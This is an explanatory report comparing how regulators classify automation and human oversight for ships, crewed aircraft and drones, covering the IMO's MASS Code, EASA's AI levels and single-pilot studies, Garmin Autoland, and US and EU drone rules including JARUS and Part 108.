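Many of the first ships to use the Code will probably be autonomous for only part of a voyage. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (June 2026) reported an agreement to study this arrangement for a very large ore carrier. The partners are the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and Avikus, which makes autonomous navigation systems. The bridge would be empty only in specific low-risk conditions, such as open ocean.

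An imaginary voyage by a ship of this kind might use the following modes:

| Part of the voyage | Who navigates | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Officers on the bridge | The master |
| Open ocean | Software, with the bridge empty | Monitoring software, with an officer on call |
| Approaching the destination | Officers on the bridge | The master |

The ship's operational envelope describes what the whole ship can safely do, including where it may sail, in what conditions and in which mode. For the ocean leg, it might set a maximum wave height and a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. The IMO gives this kind of limit as an example. Within the envelope, each system has its own ODD. After leaving port, the officers switch to autonomous navigation only once the ship meets the agreed criteria.

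On the third night, heavy rain stops the cameras from seeing. The camera system is now outside its ODD, but the radar is still tracking other ships, and the envelope allows the ship to sail on radar alone at a lower speed. The IMO calls this a degraded state. The ship slows down and continues, and the officer on call receives an alert.

Then the radar fails as well. The ship can no longer detect traffic well enough to stay within its envelope, so it enters a fallback state. It might reduce speed further, hold a steady course and call the officers to the bridge. Once they take over the lookout and steering, the ship can return to its envelope in a different mode.

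If the engine also failed near a coast, the ship might be unable to hold a course. A ship that goes beyond its fallback states should activate a contingency plan, which could mean dropping anchor, warning nearby ships and calling a tug.

Choosing a fallback state is harder at sea than on a road or a railway. A ship drifts when its engine stops, perhaps towards rocks or into the path of other ships. The IMO therefore doesn't define the fallback state as being stopped. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time, and no fallback state should create an intolerable risk.

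The company seeking approval normally drafts the envelope, much as a carmaker assigns the level of its own system. It may be tempted to set wide limits so that the bridge can be empty more often. As a safeguard, the flag state has to approve the design and see the test results, so the reliability of the envelope depends on the flag state's engineers.

### ABS and the Rhine commission

ABS still uses levels in shipping, classifying functions as smart, semi-autonomous or autonomous. A smart function gives people information and advice, a semi-autonomous one shares decisions and actions with them, and an autonomous one decides and acts under human supervision. Because ABS applies its levels to functions, they can be used alongside the Code. Collision avoidance on the ore carrier could be smart in port and autonomous in mid-ocean.

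The ABS scale also avoids the IMO's old mistake of making remote control a step towards autonomy, but its categories do not match the Code exactly. In the National Academies' comparison, ABS's autonomous category extends to level 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, where the computer acts without reference to anyone. A ship could not work that way under the Code, since the master should receive alerts at all times.

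The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, an intergovernmental body that regulates traffic on the river, adopted six levels of automation for inland vessels in 2018 and revised them in 2022. The levels are closely based on those for road vehicles, with a boatmaster in place of the driver. From level 3 upward, the system's tasks include avoiding collisions. The commission allows for remote control at several levels rather than giving it a separate level.

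The Rhine commission illustrates level 4 with a vessel that navigates a familiar stretch of canal between two locks by itself but needs a person to take it through the locks. The road scale suits inland waters better than the open sea because a canal is a known route with banks on both sides, and a vessel in difficulty can often stop or moor nearby.

However, the scales differ on oversight. Nobody has to be ready to take over a level 4 barge while it is within its conditions, but under the Code somebody would have to be ready to take over a seagoing ship with the same software. The Rhine levels are only definitions, so a boatmaster can't leave the wheelhouse just because a vessel has reached level 4. If regulators ever attach crewing rules to these levels, the crew's duties could change when a vessel passes between river and sea.

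### The timetable for a mandatory code

The IMO has set out the following steps:

- In December 2026, the 112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 112) re-establishes a working group to develop a framework for an "experience-building phase".
- In 2028, the IMO develops the mandatory code and considers a new SOLAS chapter to give it legal force.
- By 1 July 2030, it adopts the mandatory code.
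- On 1 January 2032, the mandatory code enters into force.

The IMO had not announced any outcome from MSC 112 by 5 December 2026. During the experience-building phase, it will monitor how the voluntary Code works on real ships and use the results to develop the mandatory one, according to ABS's *Brief* on the May session.

That leaves about two years of experience before the main drafting begins, and the IMO describes the number of crewless and remotely operated ships as limited. MarineLink reported that many in the industry see the partly unmanned bridge as the most realistic form of autonomous shipping in the near term. If they are right, most of the evidence will come from ships with a crew asleep on board and an officer on call, and the IMO may have to write binding rules for crewless ships while knowing much less about them.

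## Crewed aircraft: EASA's AI levels and the two-pilot rule

No regulator rates airliners by how much of the flying is automated, so crewed aviation has no equivalent of the railway grades. Certification checks whether each system on the aircraft is reliable enough for its job, and separate operating rules set how many pilots must be on board. The nearest thing to a scale comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and covers only artificial intelligence (AI).

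### Certification by severity of failure

A manufacturer that wants approval for a large aircraft works through the ways its systems could fail and what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. The worse the effect, the less likely the failure has to be. European and American guidance uses roughly this scale:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Assurance level for software |
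|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

Software needs its own column because only hardware fails at random, as EASA explains in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI (2024). Engineers don't calculate a failure rate for software. Instead, its developers must follow a process whose strictness depends on the software's level, and level A is the strictest.

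These categories grade the severity of failures rather than the level of automation. An autopilot that switches itself off in calm cruising flight gives the pilots a little more to do, but the same autopilot could kill everyone on board if it steered the wrong way just above a foggy runway.

The number of pilots still matters, because engineers assume a particular crew when they judge how bad a failure would be. A fault that two alert pilots can handle easily may be much more serious for one tired pilot. An airline could not remove a pilot without revising the rest of the safety case.

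### Who needs two pilots

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) states that commercial flights in the EU need two pilots if the aircraft has more than nine passenger seats or is a turbojet. The FAA also requires at least two pilots on airline flights.

Certification sets a minimum crew too, based mainly on workload, but the operating rules can require more pilots. The Cessna Citation M2, a small business jet, is certified for one pilot. Its owner can fly it alone, but a European charter company needs two pilots for the same jet. The requirement depends on whether the flight is commercial, not on the aircraft's automation.

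### EASA's seven AI levels

EASA publishes its AI levels in Concept Papers, which tell manufacturers what it expects before binding rules exist. Issue 02 covers levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds level 3, and took comments until 12 August. The papers are not law, but EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that the agency was already applying the first ones to certification projects through special conditions. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency's first binding rules on AI were still a proposal in September 2026.

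| Level | What the AI does | Example | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no direct user | Sorting sensor data in the background | No direct user |
| 1A | Improves the information a person receives | Predicting how fast another aircraft will climb | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Suggesting a radio frequency | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under a person's direction | Continuing or abandoning an automatic landing | Full |
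| 2B | Makes some decisions by itself and shares tasks with a person | A virtual co-pilot | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who can override it after an alert | Flying one of a fleet of drones | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody overseeing it | A flight with no human user | None |

Levels 0 and 1 differ in whether anyone uses the system directly. Level 0 is a recent addition; Issue 02 began at level 1. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes level 0 as having no link to decision-making.

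Level 1 systems that only add to what a person knows are at 1A, and those that also help with a choice are at 1B. Two options count as a choice, so a system that suggests a radio frequency is at 1B even if the pilot can only accept or change it.

At level 2, the AI can choose an action and carry it out. EASA's example is a system that decides to continue the landing at the height where a pilot must either commit to landing or climb away. The pilot can still overrule it. Issue 02 is less clear about systems that act only after a person has decided. It places a system that configures the aircraft for landing once the pilot has decided at level 2A, but a note elsewhere allows automatic action at level 1. Applicants who are unsure should assume the higher level.

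Levels 2A and 2B differ in authority, which EASA, unlike Sarter and Woods, defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. At 2A, the user can check every decision. At 2B, the system makes some decisions in "relative independence", though the user can still step in on every action. A virtual co-pilot at this level would talk with the pilot in ordinary language and redistribute tasks as the flight changed.

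### What the AI levels leave out

Under Issue 02, only systems that contain machine learning get a level. Proposed Issue 03 extends the scale to software that draws conclusions from a store of knowledge. It still excludes conventional programs in which people wrote every rule, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the paper's opening chapters. So an ordinary autopilot has no AI level, and neither does the Airbus A320 software that keeps the aircraft inside its safe limits. A landing system that learned to recognise runways from pictures would have a level, but a conventional program that landed the aircraft equally well would not.

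Engineers can trace each action of conventional software to a written requirement, but they cannot do that with a trained model, so they need other evidence. EASA's AI level helps determine how much they need, and EASA did not intend it to describe a whole aircraft.

An AI level also stays the same throughout a flight, because it is set by the most the system can do. A system that only gives advice during the climb but acts by itself in cruise has the higher level for the whole flight. EASA contrasts this with automation scales, on which the level can change during an operation, as a train's grade of automation can change along a line. A pilot therefore can't tell from the AI level alone what to watch at a given moment.

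For now, the severity of a possible failure probably restricts AI in aircraft more than EASA's AI levels do. Under Issue 02, EASA will at first accept machine learning only in components that need assurance level C or lower, so even a system that only advises the pilot is unacceptable if its errors are dangerous enough to require level A or B. Proposed Issue 03 may loosen this a little. According to mefby, an AI system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic.

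### From full oversight to an alert

Human oversight changes most between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the user oversees everything, can override the system at any time and remains accountable for the operation. At level 3, the system has full authority to make decisions and carry them out. At level 3A, a person who has been alerted can override selected decisions when safety requires it, while at level 3B no one can override the system.

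This is close to the step from continuous to on-call supervision between levels 2 and 3 on the road scale. But a level 3 driver has to be ready to drive, whereas EASA's example of a 3A user is an operator who oversees a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when an alert comes. That may be acceptable for a small drone over a field. An airliner has to reach a runway, so its 3A user would need either enough time to take control or an aircraft that could land by itself.

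EASA's summary describes 3A as "remote monitoring", but its detailed definition depends on alerts and authority, not distance. A pilot flying an aircraft by hand from an office, with an AI system offering advice, would be using level 1 AI, while a pilot in the cockpit who could override the system only after an alert might be using level 3A. The IMO's four degrees also mixed the operator's location with the system's authority.

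Proposed Issue 03 describes two kinds of oversight for level 3, according to mefby. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system designed to imitate an attentive human does the monitoring. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI while it is in use.

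Remote oversight can plausibly meet that requirement if the alert leaves enough time. Delegated oversight is much harder to reconcile with it, because a person who approved an independent monitor months earlier cannot step in during the flight. The monitor may well catch faults that a bored human would miss, and it could make flying safer, but it is hard to call this human oversight. The MASS Code also lets software supervise software, but it keeps a human master.

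Responsibility is also unsettled. In Issue 02, EASA expected that giving a system full authority would affect who is accountable. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still listed who remains responsible under advanced automation as a question for regulators to ask applicants.

### One pilot awake in cruise

EASA's example of level 2B is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. Approving such a system would not let an airline fly with one pilot, because the two-pilot rule would still apply. Manufacturers have asked EASA to consider changing that rule in two stages.

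The first stage, "extended minimum-crew operations", would leave one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other slept. This would require fewer pilots than long flights often carry now, when three or four take turns resting so that two are always on duty. In the second stage, a single pilot would operate the whole flight.

EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Rutten, Zon and Roelen compared the work of a normal crew with that of a pilot alone in cruise, in situations such as a fuel leak, a fire or a sick passenger. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. In the other, described in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) used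 an A350 simulator to assess workload, situational awareness and decision-making in normal flight and after failures.

In the experiments, the second pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and get a briefing. Today a pilot may take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes of recovery.

The hardest problem was noticing that the only pilot on duty had become unwell. In an experiment published in 1971, fellow pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a colleague, who can see sweating or odd behaviour and ask a question. Eye trackers may struggle with sunglasses, and pilots would probably reject any sensor attached to their bodies. A system that looks for strange inputs would have little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for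 a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot about every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

The pilot might also fall asleep. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off.

Waking the second pilot would not solve this at once, because grogginess can impair judgement for up to 35 minutes after sleep. The proposed procedure therefore kept the waking pilot away from the controls and out of decisions for a fixed time. Most participants in the failure experiment found the procedure hard to follow, and several called it unrealistic, especially when the waking pilot was the captain.

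A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds afterwards. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

A pilot flying alone also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the error only after the second pilot returned. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found nothing that could replace a colleague's check on every decision.

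Toilet breaks are another problem. The pilot on duty would have to stay strapped in for the planned 150 minutes, which is longer than the average time between toilet visits for healthy pilots (a little over two hours).

Some results were more favourable to the idea. Pilots in the A320 experiment rated their workload during the solo period as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. But the experiment was small, and the second pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so it provides little evidence of how well a pilot would handle a fire alone.

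### What the study established

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot in cruise is as safe as flying with two. They did not measure an accident rate, and manufacturers had not given them details of several systems meant to support the lone pilot. Better equipment could change the conclusion. Still, the burden of proof rightly falls on the companies proposing the change, since they also control much of the information needed to judge it.

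Rutten and colleagues also foresaw no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign of plans to do so. For flights with one pilot from start to finish, they set out only to do a preliminary analysis of the main hazards, so the study supports no firm conclusions about those flights beyond the problems they share with solo cruise.

In June 2025, EASA accepted the conclusion, which it said it had expected. It will now focus its rulemaking on advanced cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. In the longer term, a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness might make smaller crews possible, but only after the technology has proved useful in normal operations. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) described the change in focus as a pause.

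Testing the equipment with two pilots first makes sense, because a colleague is there if it fails. These tests could measure how often an alertness monitor raises false alarms. Regulators would eventually need other evidence of how a pilot behaves after two hours alone, because tests with two pilots could not fully show that.

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. FLYER reported the European Cockpit Association's view that plans for single-pilot airliners had stalled for the time being. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quoted a statement, which it credited to the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, calling the outcome "a clear validation" of pilots' concerns but "not a final verdict". "Not a final verdict" is closer to what the study found. Unions and manufacturers both have a financial interest in the outcome, but the problems with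 sleep and cross-checking are real.

Manufacturers had argued that existing cockpit automation was good enough for long periods with one pilot at the controls. Airbus was expected to continue its research after EASA's decision, according to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025). Airbus has already flown an A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself, but two pilots were ready to take over, so this did not test whether one pilot could manage alone.

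Expectations have slipped. In 2021, Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported that EASA's roadmap, drawing on industry forecasts, listed single-pilot airliners as possible by 2030 and fully autonomous ones by 2035. EASA planned to issue guidance for level 3 AI by 2024 but did not publish its proposal until 2026.

### Landing when no pilot can

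Small aircraft already carry systems that can take over completely. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020, for a single-engine Piper. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It selects an airport based on fuel, weather, terrain and runway length, reports its actions to air traffic control, and displays an explanation of the situation for the passengers. Then it lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

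Autoland first handled a real emergency from start to finish in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system switched itself on. Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and chose to leave it in control until the aircraft landed near Denver.

Autoland has no AI level because it runs on conventional software. A similar system that used machine learning would work much like level 2A with two conscious pilots watching, but would be closer to 3B with an unconscious pilot and untrained passengers. EASA classifies a system by the highest level it can reach, so this one would probably count as 3B even on flights where the pilots could override it.

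Autoland is meant for flights on which nobody is able to land, which would otherwise almost certainly end in a crash. A replacement for an airliner's second pilot would have to be as good as a trained colleague, on every flight and in many kinds of trouble. A system can easily improve on a near-certain crash and still fall far short of that standard, so Autoland doesn't show that an airliner can do without its second pilot.

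### The FAA's approach

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's AI levels. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) works within existing safety requirements and favours gaining experience with low-risk uses first. It distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, which is harder to approve because its behaviour can change. EASA's Issue 02 similarly covers only models that are frozen at approval.

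The two agencies differ more in how they describe AI. EASA writes of "human-AI teaming" and compares some systems to a co-pilot. The FAA advises against treating AI as if it were a person, and wants responsibility to stay with the people who design and use it. The FAA's approach is safer for a regulator, because describing AI as a "team member" when it cannot be held accountable may obscure which people are accountable.

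The FAA's *Urban Air Mobility Concept of Operations* (2023) outlines three stages of automation for air taxis. People first control the automation directly, then actively monitor it, and finally wait for an alert before acting. The final stage is on-call supervision and resembles EASA's level 3A. The stages describe how the industry might develop and don't change anyone's legal duties.

An older American rule does let equipment replace a pilot. Charter flights carrying passengers under instrument flight rules normally need a second pilot, but the FAA can authorise an operator to use an approved autopilot instead on aircraft with no more than nine passenger seats. Approval does not depend on how advanced the autopilot is, and the remaining pilot still has to supervise the whole flight.

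## Drones: autonomous control levels and risk categories

Drones have nobody on board, so they cannot be graded by the number of people they carry, as the railway grades and the IMO's four degrees partly do for trains and ships. American military engineers graded drones by what they could do themselves. Civil regulators mostly classify drone flights by the harm they could cause, and European law uses the word "autonomous" only for flights in which no pilot can intervene.

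### The Air Force's control levels

Bruce Clough, an engineer at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, explained the laboratory's autonomous control levels in a 2002 paper, *Metrics, Schmetrics!* They run from 0 to 10, and each has an entry in four columns: observe, orient, decide and act. The columns come from the fighter pilot John Boyd's model of combat, in which the side that gets through these steps faster has the advantage. They are close to the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. Six of the eleven levels, in simplified form, are:

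| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Senses its own attitude; carries a nose camera | Sends data to the pilot | The pilot decides | Follows the pilot's commands |
| 1 | Uses preloaded mission data and navigation sensors | Tests its own equipment and reports its status | Follows preprogrammed plans, including plans for giving up | Flies miles away from other aircraft |
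| 3 | Keeps a history of its own condition | Works out how serious a fault is and compensates for most faults | Goes home if it can no longer do the mission | Completes a plan that people gave it |
| 6 | Senses at long range, with extra data from elsewhere | Receives goals for its group and estimates where the enemy is | Plans routes jointly with other aircraft | The group reaches its goal with little supervision |
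| 8 | Infers what nearby friends and enemies intend | Receives broader goals and infers the enemy's tactics | Plans tactics with the group and chooses some targets | The group achieves a strategic goal with little supervision |
| 10 | Knows about everything in the area of fighting | Coordinates as necessary | Can be totally independent | Needs little guidance |

Up to level 4, the levels mainly measure how well a single aircraft handles problems. At level 2 it can accept a new plan from the ground, and at level 4 it can work out a new route on its own. From level 5 up, they describe groups of aircraft. The Air Force wanted a few people to be able to direct many combat aircraft, and aircraft that divide targets among themselves have more to work out than one flying alone. As a result, the scale has no obvious place above level 4 for a very capable aircraft that always works alone.

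A group of drones doesn't rank high on the scale just because it is large. The hundreds of drones in a typical light show are at about level 1 by Clough's criteria, even though they look like a swarm, because each follows a path that a designer loaded beforehand.

Clough's scale ranks drones by what the machine can do, so a drone that a pilot flies by joystick is at level 0, however far away the pilot is. An aircraft with nobody on board can therefore be at the bottom of Clough's scale, while a self-driving train with nobody on board is at the top of the railway scale. Clough's scale provides little information about human oversight, because a level 3 drone might have an operator watching it constantly or nobody watching at all.

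The top of the scale is also vague. Engineers can test whether an aircraft compensates for a jammed control surface, but it is hard to imagine a test of whether it knows about everything in the combat area.

### From levels to frameworks

The US defence department used a version of the scale in its drone roadmaps of 2002 and 2005, both to describe existing aircraft and to set targets for future ones. The charts put aircraft then in service, such as the Predator, near the bottom and showed future combat drones reaching the levels for groups of aircraft.

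Ten years after Clough's paper, the Defense Science Board, which advises the department on science, recommended that it stop debating levels of autonomy. The Board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), found that levels did little to help designers. It proposed asking instead which decisions people and machines should each make, how that division should change during a mission, and what trade-offs each choice would involve. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) similarly favoured flexible autonomy, in which control of a function can pass back and forth between person and machine. Clough's levels are now used mainly in engineering research, and no civil rule for drones in the US or the EU depends on them.

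Another attempt to improve on the levels, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), started earlier and covers vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. By 2003, US agencies had at least five different scales for unmanned vehicles. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought the agencies together to develop ALFUS and listed Clough among the contributors.

Despite its name, ALFUS is mainly a way of scoring a system on three separate axes:

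- Mission complexity covers the tactics involved, cooperation with others, planning, and awareness of the situation.
- Environmental complexity covers such things as terrain, weather and how many obstacles there are.
- Human independence covers how little the system relies on people while it carries out the mission.

An evaluator breaks a mission into tasks, scores each task on several measures for each axis, and combines the results. The scores apply to a particular system, mission and place, which is why NIST uses the term "contextual autonomous capability". A drone that scores well over farmland could score badly between tall buildings.

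NIST outlined a summary scale from 0 to 10, but reducing the three axes to one number loses most of the information. A survey drone that maps an empty desert without help might score 2 for mission, 2 for environment and 8 for independence. A rescue drone that searches a damaged building while its operator makes most of the decisions might score 5, 5 and 2. Both average 4. If the evaluator gives independence double weight, the survey drone rises to 5 and the rescue drone falls to 3.5. The result depends on the weights, and there is no neutral way to choose them.

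Like ALFUS, War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* splits autonomy into three dimensions, but its dimensions are the relationship between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision being automated. The third helps account for how much harm a wrong decision could do, which the ALFUS axes do not directly measure. Similar software could choose when to take a photograph or when to release a weapon, and civil regulators are mainly concerned with the possible harm.

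### Automatic and autonomous flight

Clough distinguished an automatic system, such as an autopilot that carries out a plan exactly as programmed, from an autonomous one, which can choose what to do without outside influence. Article 2(17) of Regulation 2019/947, the EU's main regulation on flying drones, instead defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". In an automatic operation, according to EASA's guidance, the drone follows preprogrammed instructions but the pilot can intervene at any time.

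Under the EU definition, a drone that plans its own route, avoids other aircraft and picks a landing site is not autonomous if a pilot could call it back. A much simpler drone that follows a fixed route and has no radio would be autonomous. Taken literally, the definition might even cover a free-flight model glider, because nobody can steer it after launch.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, defines both autonomous aircraft and autonomous operations in its 2011 circular on unmanned aircraft. An autonomous aircraft is one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight", which is nearly the same as the EU's test. But an autonomous operation is one in which the aircraft is flying without pilot intervention. That could include a flight on which the pilot was able to step in but had no reason to, which would not be autonomous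 under the EU's definition.

eVTOL News defends the intervention test as objective, because nobody has to judge how complex the machine's task is. It also separates supervising from observing. A person who watches and could press a stop button is supervising, even if they never press it, while a person who watches without being able to act is only observing. On Mars, for example, radio signals take too long for anyone on Earth to supervise a vehicle moment by moment.

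The test is easier to apply than Clough's columns. Its weakness is that the ability to intervene is a matter of degree. If a pilot has only two seconds to prevent a collision, a working stop button does not make the pilot's supervision effective. A regulator who relied on the definition alone would treat this flight the same as one where the pilot had two minutes.

Under EASA's guidance, if the radio link fails or an emergency procedure leaves the pilot unable to change the drone's course, that part of the flight does not count as autonomous. The MASS Code has no such exception for ships.

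### Three categories of risk

The EU's drone rules do not use a scale of automation. They divide flights into three categories according to risk:

- The open category is for low-risk flights, which need no authorisation in advance. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, generally stay within the pilot's sight and within 120 metres of the ground, and keep away from crowds.
- The specific category is for flights that break one or more of those limits, such as most flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The operator normally assesses the risk and applies to the national aviation authority for authorisation.
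- The certified category is for flights that carry people, flights of large drones over crowds, and flights with cargo that could seriously endanger bystanders in a crash. Its requirements are similar to those for crewed aircraft.

EU rules permit automatic drone flight in the open, specific and certified categories, but autonomous flight only in the last two. EASA says autonomous drones need more checking than the open category provides, because manufacturers there mostly declare that their products meet the rules. This threshold depends on whether a pilot can intervene, not on an automation level.

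The operator's duty to designate a remote pilot also changes at this point. In the specific category, the operator must designate one for every flight, except in autonomous operations, where it must ensure that each of the pilot's tasks is assigned to a person or system. The law therefore provides for flights with no pilot, although the operator remains responsible for them. Shipping, by contrast, keeps a human master in every mode.

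Applicants in the specific category commonly use a method from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators from around the world. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sorts flights into six assurance levels, I to VI. The applicant first scores the risk to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, then separately scores the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft. Precautions such as a parachute can lower the scores, which together determine the assurance level. Higher levels require stricter safety objectives and stronger evidence that the operator meets them.

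The drone's automation level is not one of the inputs. Automation still matters later, when the applicant has to show that the equipment works and that staff can handle it.

### The JARUS automation levels

JARUS has a separate scale for automation. According to EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, confusion over the word "autonomy" led the group to write a common framework. The methodology that JARUS (2023) published has six levels:

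| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | The person does everything |
| 1 | Assisted operation | The machine supports the person from outside the task |
| 2 | Task reduction | The machine does part of the task |
| 3 | Supervised automation | The machine does the task while a person monitors it and steps in if necessary |
| 4 | Manage by exception | The machine does the task and alerts a person if there is a problem |
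| 5 | Full automation | The machine does the task and nobody can intervene in real time |

Human oversight is continuous at level 3 and on call at level 4, a change that comes one level later than on the road scale. Level 5 matches the EU's idea of autonomy because both depend on whether anyone can intervene.

JARUS applies its levels to functions within an operational design domain (ODD), so one drone can have several levels at once. An avoidance manoeuvre may happen too fast for anyone to stop it, which puts that function at level 5. But if the pilot can still order the drone to land, the flight as a whole is not an autonomous operation under EU law. The levels are for assessment and do not by themselves change anyone's legal duties.

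### How many drones one person may oversee

Under Part 107, the current American rules for small commercial drones, the FAA's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* (2016) bars anyone from acting as remote pilot for more than one drone at a time. Most Part 107 flights must also stay within sight of the pilot or a chain of observers, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, and flying farther requires an individual waiver. This seriously limits inspections after a disaster, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles.

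The FAA has proposed rules, Part 108, to make flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) routine, but they are not yet in force. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version had been under federal review since July. The legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December 2026.

According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the proposal would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds to fly at or below 400 feet. Lower-risk operators would need a permit, while those with larger fleets or with bigger or faster drones would need a certificate, which involves a more thorough review. Restrictions on flying over people would depend on population density, which is divided into five categories. As in Europe, the requirements would increase with risk.

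A certified operator would have an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. DroneXL (2025) quoted the FAA as saying that pilot certification does not suit the kind of drone the agency has in mind, because more autonomous aircraft change what a pilot does.

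The proposal sets no fixed limit on the number of drones per coordinator. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, summarises the test as no more aircraft than the coordinator can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would evaluate case by case any plan to fly several drones at once. The proposal does set fixed limits on fleet size. Pillsbury, a law firm, gives the example of 100 drones for a company with a package delivery permit, however many coordinators it employs.

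The reference to emergencies is important because many alerts can arrive at once. If each of 20 drones needs help once in 100 hours of flying, their coordinator will get one alert every five hours on average, but a sudden storm or mobile network failure could affect all 20 together. If each problem takes 30 seconds to resolve, the last drone will wait more than nine minutes. An operator's evidence should therefore cover the worst few minutes as well as the average day. A single national ratio would probably be too strict for some fleets and too lax for others.

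Part 108 could also require automation, which is unusual. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), coordinators would give high-level commands through a simplified interface instead of flying the drone themselves. Industry groups objected that this would in effect rule out manual control. Their objection has merit, since an inspector looking at a damaged power line may want to move the drone by hand. But a coordinator without a pilot's training might make an emergency worse by taking the controls.

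Drones would have to give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position, but in some areas pilots of crewed aircraft without a suitable transmitter would have to give way to drones. This would be difficult because a small drone is hard to see from a cockpit. In January 2026 the FAA reopened this part of the proposal for public comment. Ryan noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

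### One delivery under three systems

Suppose a drone 1.5 metres across carries a parcel five kilometres over a European suburb, out of its operator's sight. It follows a route the operator uploaded, compensates if a motor fails, and returns to base if its battery runs low. One person oversees several such drones and acts when alerted.

On Clough's scale, the drone is at about level 3 because it can handle faults but relies on people for a new route. If it can also swerve to avoid another aircraft, it has a level 5 ability, so even this simple drone doesn't fit a single level.

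On the JARUS scale, following the route is level 4, because the overseer waits for alerts. Lowering the parcel might be level 3 if someone has to watch through a camera to check that the garden is clear.

Under EU rules, the flight is in the specific category because the drone is out of the pilot's sight. For a drone of this size flying over fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre, the JARUS risk assessment starts with a ground risk of 6. The operator might subtract one point because most people below are indoors and another for a parachute, which leaves 4. The air risk, graded from a to d, would typically start at c over a town, and the operator might lower it to b by showing that few aircraft fly there. A ground risk of 4 and an air risk of b give assurance level III.

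Changing one feature of the delivery at a time shows how independent the three systems are:

| Version of the flight | Clough's level | JARUS level for following the route | EU category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight as described | 3 | 4 | Specific |
| A pilot steers a basic drone by video link | 0 | 0 | Specific |
| The same drone as in the first row, but nobody can intervene | 3 | 5 | Specific, as an autonomous operation |
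| The flight as described, with cargo that could seriously endanger bystanders in a crash | 3 | 4 | Certified |

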